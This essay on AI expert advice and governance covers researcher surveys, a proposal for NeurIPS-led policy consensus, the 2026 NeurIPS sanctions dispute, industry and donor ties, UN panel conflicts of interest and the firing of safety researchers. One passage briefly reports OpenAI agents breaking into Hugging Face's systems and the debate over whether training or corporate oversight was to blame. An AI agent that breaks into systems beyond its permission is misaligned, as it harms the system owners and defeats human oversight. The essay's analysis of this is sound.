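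The great majority of people the two teams emailed did not reply, and neither team can say what they think. The UCL sample also has gaps. Only 8% of those who named a country worked in China, which is probably well below China's share of the field, and the questionnaire was in English. More than three quarters worked at universities or research organisations, although most new AI PhDs in North America now go to companies.

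### Signatories and their colleagues

The UCL team, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views among researchers. An obvious way to test this is to ask researchers whether they agree with the 2023 statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio and others, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Pollsters have put the same statement to other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The large surveys of AI researchers used different questions, so they allow only an indirect comparison.

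Hinton said in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Hinton's estimate is therefore well within the range of his colleagues' views, and so is the position of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio but dismisses the danger. The signatories are less typical in what they choose to talk about, because most researchers, if they have to pick one worry, pick something other than extinction.

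Researchers may not know what their colleagues believe. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people, mostly natural language processing researchers, asking for their own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically every important problem in the field, but respondents guessed on average that 47% did. They may have overestimated support for this view because its enthusiasts were prominent. People could similarly overestimate support for any view that famous researchers repeat often, including views about risk.

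### A proposal for NeurIPS

Surveys only record researchers' opinions. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researcher who helped write the EU code and the California report, argues that researchers should also work out what they can agree on. He divides the scientific work behind policy into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming consensus, which means bringing experts, through argument, to a position they generally accept. NeurIPS and other conferences already generate plenty of evidence, and Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of it, but he found no established process for forming consensus.

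Bommasani picked NeurIPS for its size and reputation. More than 16,000 people from many branches of the field attended in person in 2024, and he thinks governments would take its conclusions seriously. He rejected the AI summits because politicians run them. At the first, in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk"; at the third, in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about safety. Other conferences cover less of the field, and the safety report's team already has enough work. Bommasani wrote most of his argument before the UN created its own scientific panel on AI.

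His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), from which he draws several lessons:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of countries, sexes, institutions and disciplines.
2. The experts work only on subjects they know, in three groups, and reach agreement by discussion instead of voting.
3. Where they can't agree, they say so, using fixed terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and can attach their dissents.
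4. Outsiders review the drafts in several rounds, and authors declare conflicts of interest at the start.
5. Governments go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

Bommasani also reports the serious criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can exclude extreme possibilities from the text, because people agree most easily on the expected outcome. He admits that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS process might therefore have least to offer on the question that has publicly divided the field.

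He proposes starting with cheap pilots. A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A one-year special track would publish papers that survey scientists' views, reconcile conflicting studies or suggest ways to reach agreement. NeurIPS would also hold debates on disputed subjects and poll researchers before and after the conference. If the pilots failed, NeurIPS could drop the idea.

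Bommasani suggests trying the method on two questions, the first being which evaluations of AI models to trust. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have never settled which methods those are. They could agree on whether a test measures what it is supposed to and what it costs to run, or at least identify dangers that nobody has a good test for yet.

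The second is where to set the thresholds that decide which models or companies a law covers. Most laws so far have used the amount of computing that went into training. Developers can measure this fairly reliably, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Data on how people use a model after its release would reflect the actual risk better but be harder to collect. Researchers disagree about whether to keep computing thresholds, abandon them, or combine them with other measures. California's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, which suggests that neither was based on firm science.

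### Should a conference do this?

Bommasani expects many researchers to object that conferences should not involve themselves in policy. He answers that peer review already helps scientists settle what they believe, that NeurIPS already invites papers on AI policy, and that its scope has always grown. He would also limit the questions to those that depend on technical knowledge, excluding ones such as whether to regulate AI now.

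The first of these answers is weak. Reviewers decide whether one paper is good enough to publish, which is very different from taking a position on behalf of a field. The restriction to technical questions helps more, but it is hard to maintain. A threshold determines which companies have to obey a law, and companies with a stake in the result employ many of the people who would discuss it and help pay for the conference. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage this the way it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest.

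He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too. Opponents can often agree on something less obvious, such as the need for better measurement, or on how to reduce their uncertainty. His example is the dispute over releasing models for anyone to download. Experts still disagree about how dangerous this is, but they broadly accept that they should measure the extra risk compared with what people could already do.

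That example is persuasive, but the climate comparison is less so. Atmospheric physics doesn't change while a committee deliberates, but a consensus on AI evaluations could be out of date by the next conference. A working group that met all year could at least revise it, which favours that pilot over the one-year track. NeurIPS would also have to decide who counts, since anyone who pays can register for a conference.

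NeurIPS does not appear to have taken up the proposal. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* lists calls for position papers, reproducibility studies, competitions and workshops, among others, but none for work on policy consensus. NeurIPS (2026) lists no chair or committee for such work and describes the foundation's purpose as the exchange of research advances. A workshop or debate at the conference, in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, could still take up one of his questions.

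*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts set priorities among AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others said. This can show how far the group converges, but the organisers choose who is in it.

### The sanctions rule of March 2026

Bommasani's case assumes that researchers everywhere can take part in NeurIPS. The foundation that runs the conference put that in doubt on 23 March 2026, when it published that year's handbook. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions because it is subject to American law. The handbook linked to a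 US Treasury search tool that covers several sanctions lists. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) names Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology among the companies and universities under some kind of American sanction.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a society of computer scientists, asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS and to stop reviewing for it. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott. The protest extended beyond China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not review that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

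The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). On 27 March, CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It would also stop counting papers at that year's conference as representative achievements in applications for its projects.

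NeurIPS reversed course later on 27 March, according to a wire report by Baptista. The foundation apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said the link had gone to a tool covering far more restrictions than the law required it to apply. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, covers only "Specially Designated Nationals" and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Specially Designated Nationals are people and organisations on a list with whom Americans generally may not do business. The page attributes the list to the State Department, but the Treasury keeps it.

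The reversal narrowed the exclusion but did not end it. According to Tang, the shorter list includes about 873 Chinese entities, though most of them presumably never submit papers to AI conferences. NeurIPS says its policy now matches its earlier practice and that of ACM and IEEE. IEEE faced similar disputes in 2004, when the Treasury dropped a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, and in 2019, when IEEE retreated from restrictions on Huawei researchers after Chinese academics objected.

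The foundation has no power to change American sanctions law, but it published a rule affecting thousands of researchers without checking it properly, and no body representing those researchers had to approve it first. Protest worked within four days, although the timing cannot show whether CAST's money, the threatened boycotts or the lawyers' second review mattered most. A policy consensus from NeurIPS would have the same weakness. Chinese researchers might reasonably ask whether they could count on taking part the following year.

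CAST is not a neutral source on what Chinese researchers want, either. It works under the leadership of the Communist Party, and its sanctions on NeurIPS affected Chinese scholars who had hoped to attend. After one government's law limited who could take part, an organisation close to another government discouraged its own country's scientists from doing so.

Some researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because American visas were hard to get. Holding the main conference in Sydney, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, helps with visas but less with sanctions, which bind American reviewers and editors wherever the foundation is based.

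### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Researchers who worry about AI's harms are themselves divided between those who study the damage that existing systems do, often under the name of AI ethics, and the safety research community. A 2025 study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller of 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language conferences found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. About 5% of the papers supplied over 85% of the links between the two, so a small number of authors connect them. Some separation is normal between any two specialties, since people write papers with those who work on the same problems. But a government that picks its advisers through personal recommendation could easily draw them all from one community without meaning to.

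Funding has helped keep them apart. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described in *First Monday* how AI safety grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk, with their own online forums, career advice, forecasting projects and prizes. They called the result an epistemic community, in roughly Haas's sense. Donors with these interests gave safety researchers some independence from technology companies but left them dependent on a few philanthropists with strong views about which risks matter.

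Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the case for concentrating on present harms in their reply to the pause letter of March 2023. They argued that companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from the people responsible. This case rests on evidence. Regulators can find the victims, measure the damage and often act under existing laws. O’Donovan and colleagues similarly urge officials to work on risks that already concern the public.

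Safety researchers answer that waiting for victims before acting is a poor rule, because a catastrophe may leave nobody able to learn from it. Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote in *Science* in 2024 that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would have funded work by both safety and ethics researchers.

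Whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms is partly a question of fact. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This undercuts the claim that such warnings distract the public, but leaves open whether they distract legislators or funders, who have limited time and money to allocate.

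The labels also exaggerate the difference in daily work. In a 2025 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found that much of the research on AI safety dealt with practical faults in current systems, such as models that fail on unfamiliar data. They warned that equating safety with existential risk could put off researchers who do this work but don't fear such a risk.

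The UCL data suggest that the choice of advisers would still affect the advice. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men, and women made up only 18% of the sample.

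## Industry influence on expert advice about AI, 2024–2026

Many experts who advise governments on AI work for the companies that make it. Others depend on those companies for money, computing power or access to unreleased models. These ties do not prove that the advice is biased. Public comments on US rules are the easiest place to look for signs of bias, because agencies usually publish them.

### Who cites evidence in public comments

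Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664. Most of the comments they dropped were shorter than two pages, and the rest were mainly copies from mass campaigns or files without readable text. They used a language model to identify the citations. In a test on comments the team had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form.

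Long comments naturally contain more citations than short ones, so the team used a regression to compare comments of equal length. They also adjusted for differences between dockets (the files agencies keep on each proposal) and for organisations that comment repeatedly.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
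| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

A typical business comment has about 4 citations, and a university comment of the same length would have about 9.6, or 2.4 times as many. Most of the difference comes from research articles, which universities cite about eight times as often as businesses do. Doubling the length of a comment also multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university comment would be expected to have about as many citations.

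Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through an information advantage. Their study only partly tests Wagner's argument, which was about volume, because the regression compares comments of equal length and so removes much of the volume that worried her. Businesses documented their claims less than most other organisations did, but a company that submits forty pages with few sources can still tie up an agency's staff. Businesses also sent 709 of the comments in the sample, more than any other group.

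Preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) made up 41.9% of the citations to research. All the groups relied on them to a similar degree. About 43.5% of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Officials who ignored preprints would miss much of the field's recent work, but using them requires judging their quality without reviewers' help.

More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of these, 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations, so the habit belongs to particular organisations more than to industry. Of the research papers cited in university comments, 40.3% were the university's own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research.

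The team also applies Pielke's roles, calling civil society organisations honest brokers and businesses issue advocates. A count of citations is not enough to support these labels, because a campaign group can cite twenty sources that all favour the same policy, and the team did not record what the commenters wanted.

The study also did not measure whether any citation changed a rule, since many of the 40 proceedings have produced no regulation. It does not treat scientific societies as a separate category, so its results cannot show whether ACM or IEEE documents its claims better than a company does. A society's influence is hard to trace even in a single docket. In the docket on Harrison.ai's petition, for example, the FDA had its own evidence for the denial, which also made the American College of Radiology's ten proposed conditions irrelevant.

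### Company money in AI research

Companies have other ways to influence officials, and most leave less of a record. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, draws on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. The interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17), in which companies influence which problems officials take up, and advocacy such as lobbying (13). Ten described what the paper calls academic capture, the use of funding and other ties to influence university research. Nine mentioned companies' control over information, seven the prestige of industry experts, and seven the media.

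In the seventeen interviews, experts worried mainly that industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. The interviews are evidence of where well-informed people expect to find influence, but not of how often it works. Some interviewees may also have called a policy captured because they disliked it.

Firmer numbers exist for industry's place in research. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. They also found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reported in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large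 technology companies.

These figures measure dependence, but a researcher can take a company's money and still criticise it. Other fields have better evidence that money affects what people cite. Tran and colleagues mention a study of comments on the FDA's tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest. They also cite Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, who argue that companies can use technical claims about AI safety to steer officials towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. If they are right, even sound safety research could serve a company's interests.

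Sometimes the problem is that nobody discloses a company's funding. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI designed to test AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known either. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that the group should have been more open. OpenAI may have earned the score honestly, but readers would have wanted to know that it had paid for the test.

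Conferences have similar ties. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that industry is represented in its leadership. His comparison of these ties to reviewers' conflicts of interest is weak, because a conference can't step away from its sponsors as easily as a reviewer can hand a paper to someone else.

### The demand for more evidence

Companies often respond to a proposed rule by asking for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against delaying regulation until that evidence exists. It points out that the companies facing regulation do much of the research and influence much of the rest, so a lack of evidence about a harm may mean only that nobody looked for it. It also argues that industries in earlier disputes demanded proof as part of a "Deny and Delay Playbook" and delayed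 rules until long after the public needed them. The paper proposes starting with laws that produce evidence and sets out 15 goals for them, including model registration, risk assessments and access for outside researchers.

Their main example of industry's involvement is a 2024 essay by Bommasani and 16 others in favour of evidence-based AI policy. Five of the 17 had company ties that were not secret but that the essay did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had founded firms such as Databricks and World Labs. World Labs is Fei-Fei Li's company, and Governor Newsom chose her that September to help lead California's expert group.

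Defenders of evidence-based policy reply that they do not want officials to wait passively for evidence. In a later version of the essay, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and his co-authors asked for laws that would produce evidence sooner, through testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring for harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Bommasani concedes in his NeurIPS paper that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but he would still rather pursue them aggressively than have governments make policy without scientists.

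The two camps agree on much of what to do first. They disagree about what to do before the evidence arrives, and about whether companies should have to show that a model is safe or governments should have to show that it is dangerous. California's experience supports both camps. The state enacted a law within months of the final report from Li's group, so the appeal to evidence did not prevent regulation, but the stricter bill that Li opposed had already failed.

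Tran and colleagues note that businesses call for "evidence-based policymaking" but cite less evidence than any other kind of organisation in their sample.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Safety researchers who avoid company money often depend on a few philanthropists, some of whom have invested in AI companies. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), one of the largest donors to AI safety research.

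Epoch AI is one group that depends heavily on such donors. Its website lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Tallinn and Schmidt's foundation have also contributed. Epoch publishes the amounts and dates, so readers can at least take them into account.

Critics have used these ties to make a much larger accusation. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He therefore argued that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was "on Anthropic's payroll" and could not judge the company independently, because METR's funders would suffer if Anthropic failed.

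That last sentence is wrong as it stands. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. A foundation with most of its wealth in one company does have a reason to want that company to prosper, even if the founder can no longer keep the gains. But it is unclear what regulation the foundation would favor, since strict rules might hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, or might slow the whole industry and reduce the value of the shares. Bass argues from incentives, but to establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, someone would have to show, for example, that METR had treated Anthropic more gently than its competitors and that the donors had intended this.

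People also move between the donors and the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the foundation after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic earlier that year. In Britain, the chair of a government-backed innovation agency took a prominent role at Anthropic and, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, will withdraw from matters that involve the company. Withdrawal works well for a decision on a single contract but less well for decisions about AI in general, since almost any AI policy affects Anthropic.

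### The UN panel's conflicts of interest

The same donors figure in a dispute over the UN's scientific panel on AI. On 25 September 2026, Byline Times (2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the outlet exposed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2023, the outlet's investigation *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) had warned that private interests might unduly influence Britain's AI advisers.

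Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, has ties of this kind. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to develop safer forms of AI. Its initial funding of nearly $30 million came from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, according to The Decoder. All three were early investors in Anthropic or are financed by such investors. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. By January 2026 LawZero's backers also included the Gates Foundation, Fortune (2026) reported.

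Bengio says he made LawZero a nonprofit to protect its research from commercial and government pressure. His public positions do not suggest that he is beholden to Anthropic or OpenAI. When the panel published a brief that September on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, he said the case raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained", according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The donors may matter more for the subjects he works on. They have long funded research on catastrophic risk, and an expert who shares their priorities needs no pressure from them to write about it.

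When the UN presented its panel's first report, it described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". That is too strong, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. In its FAQ, the UN says only that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, such as recusal, where necessary. If so, the UN probably knew about some conflicts from the start, and acknowledging them in September was less of a reversal than it sounded.

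But the public has not seen the declarations. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in July that the report contained no declarations from individual members. The report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund based on technology wealth) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues said this was "not evidence of capture", but they wanted the panel to follow the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The climate panel, the IPCC, keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them.

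Governments can settle such matters by adopting the rules themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the IPCC's member states decide its conflict-of-interest policy in a plenary session. The resolution that created the AI panel did not assign that task to anyone, which spared the panel one kind of political control but left its conflict-of-interest rules with less authority.

Tucker and colleagues also found that the report's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, a problem that declarations of interest would not solve. The report itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel could hardly avoid some of this reliance, because companies often have the only data, but it could have told readers how it corrected for it.

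The critics disclosed interests of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the publication that ran the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Dignum has also opposed emphasis on the risks of future AI since at least 2019, when she reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group over the subject.

In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in treated a company's failure of security and oversight as a mysterious fault in the model. They say that the model did what its designers had set it up to do and that the obvious response is to hold the company liable. The brief mentioned liability but emphasized how hard it would be to prove what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable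 care.

This point about framing is serious because a company benefits if people blame its product for having a mind of its own. But it is somewhat unfair to the panel, which called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. The brief also attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". A fault in training and a failure of oversight can both exist, and a court could hold the company responsible for either.

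Kahl raises a related problem in Britain. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to support the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired. That July Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research programme funded by government, industry and philanthropists. The programme later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for a project he leads. A minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not say what interests its members had declared. Kahl complains that each institution checked its own decision, and nobody showed that they had considered Bengio's roles together. He makes no allegation against Bengio.

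### Is there enough expertise outside the companies?

Governments have a practical defence for consulting people with such ties. Companies build nearly all the most capable models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. A government that barred everyone with a link to industry might get advice from people who had never seen the systems in question. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to companies that are "not disinterested". It treats this as a reason for caution about regulating AI at all, whereas Casper and his co-authors fear that companies will use their position to prevent regulation.

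UN bodies have leaned towards including people with industry ties. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Tallinn and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as members of the group that proposed the scientific panel. Before the UN settled the design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended filling the panel's main committee with experts who had no direct ties to industry or government, but the UN chose disclosure of such ties instead.

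The EU set stricter rules for its scientific panel under the AI Act. Members may not work for or have a contract with a company that provides AI systems, and they must keep their declarations of interest up to date. The rule has not kept out the best-known scientists, since Bengio sits on the panel. This suggests that the shortage of independent experts is less severe than companies' defenders imply, at least for a body that mainly reviews other people's evidence. Independent testing of a new model is harder, because even an evaluator with no financial ties needs the company's permission to study it before release.

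The scarcity of AI experts is a good reason to listen to those who work for companies, but it doesn't justify giving them a vote or keeping their interests private. The FDA's device panels have long included a manufacturers' representative who can speak but not vote, and a similar seat could give an AI panel access to what companies' experts know.

### Can employees advise freely?

Companies' safety researchers know the most about unreleased models, so officials and outside evaluators need them to speak candidly. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company released former employees from the agreements. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies then published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about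 risks.

Some people voice their concerns publicly only when they leave a company. Euronews (2026) reported in February that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that she had "deep reservations" about the company's strategy.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

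The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control who shares details of unreleased models, particularly after a security failure like that summer's, and an employee can break the company's rules while trying to do the job well. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the researchers sent, what METR was entitled to see, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. In one earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said he had only shared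 a harmless safety document with outside researchers for feedback.

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, its remaining staff may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. That matters beyond OpenAI because METR relies partly on what company staff will tell it, and the UN panel drew on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

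More than 1,100 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* ten weeks before the dismissals, so the dismissals do not show that employees in general are afraid to speak. But signing a public letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than giving an outsider specific information about one's employer's model, and regulators need that information more than they need public letters.

The day before OpenAI's announcement, Bengio had published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Researchers who followed this advice could criticise their former employers more freely and would be eligible for bodies such as the EU's panel. But they would lose access to the newest models, and their knowledge would start to go out of date within months. The companies would still have to write the safety standards they promised the White House by the end of January 2027, with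 fewer staff inclined to make them strict.

Carlsmith made the opposite choice the year before. In his post about it, he wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the text to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it. This is a small sign that staying inside can limit how freely people speak.
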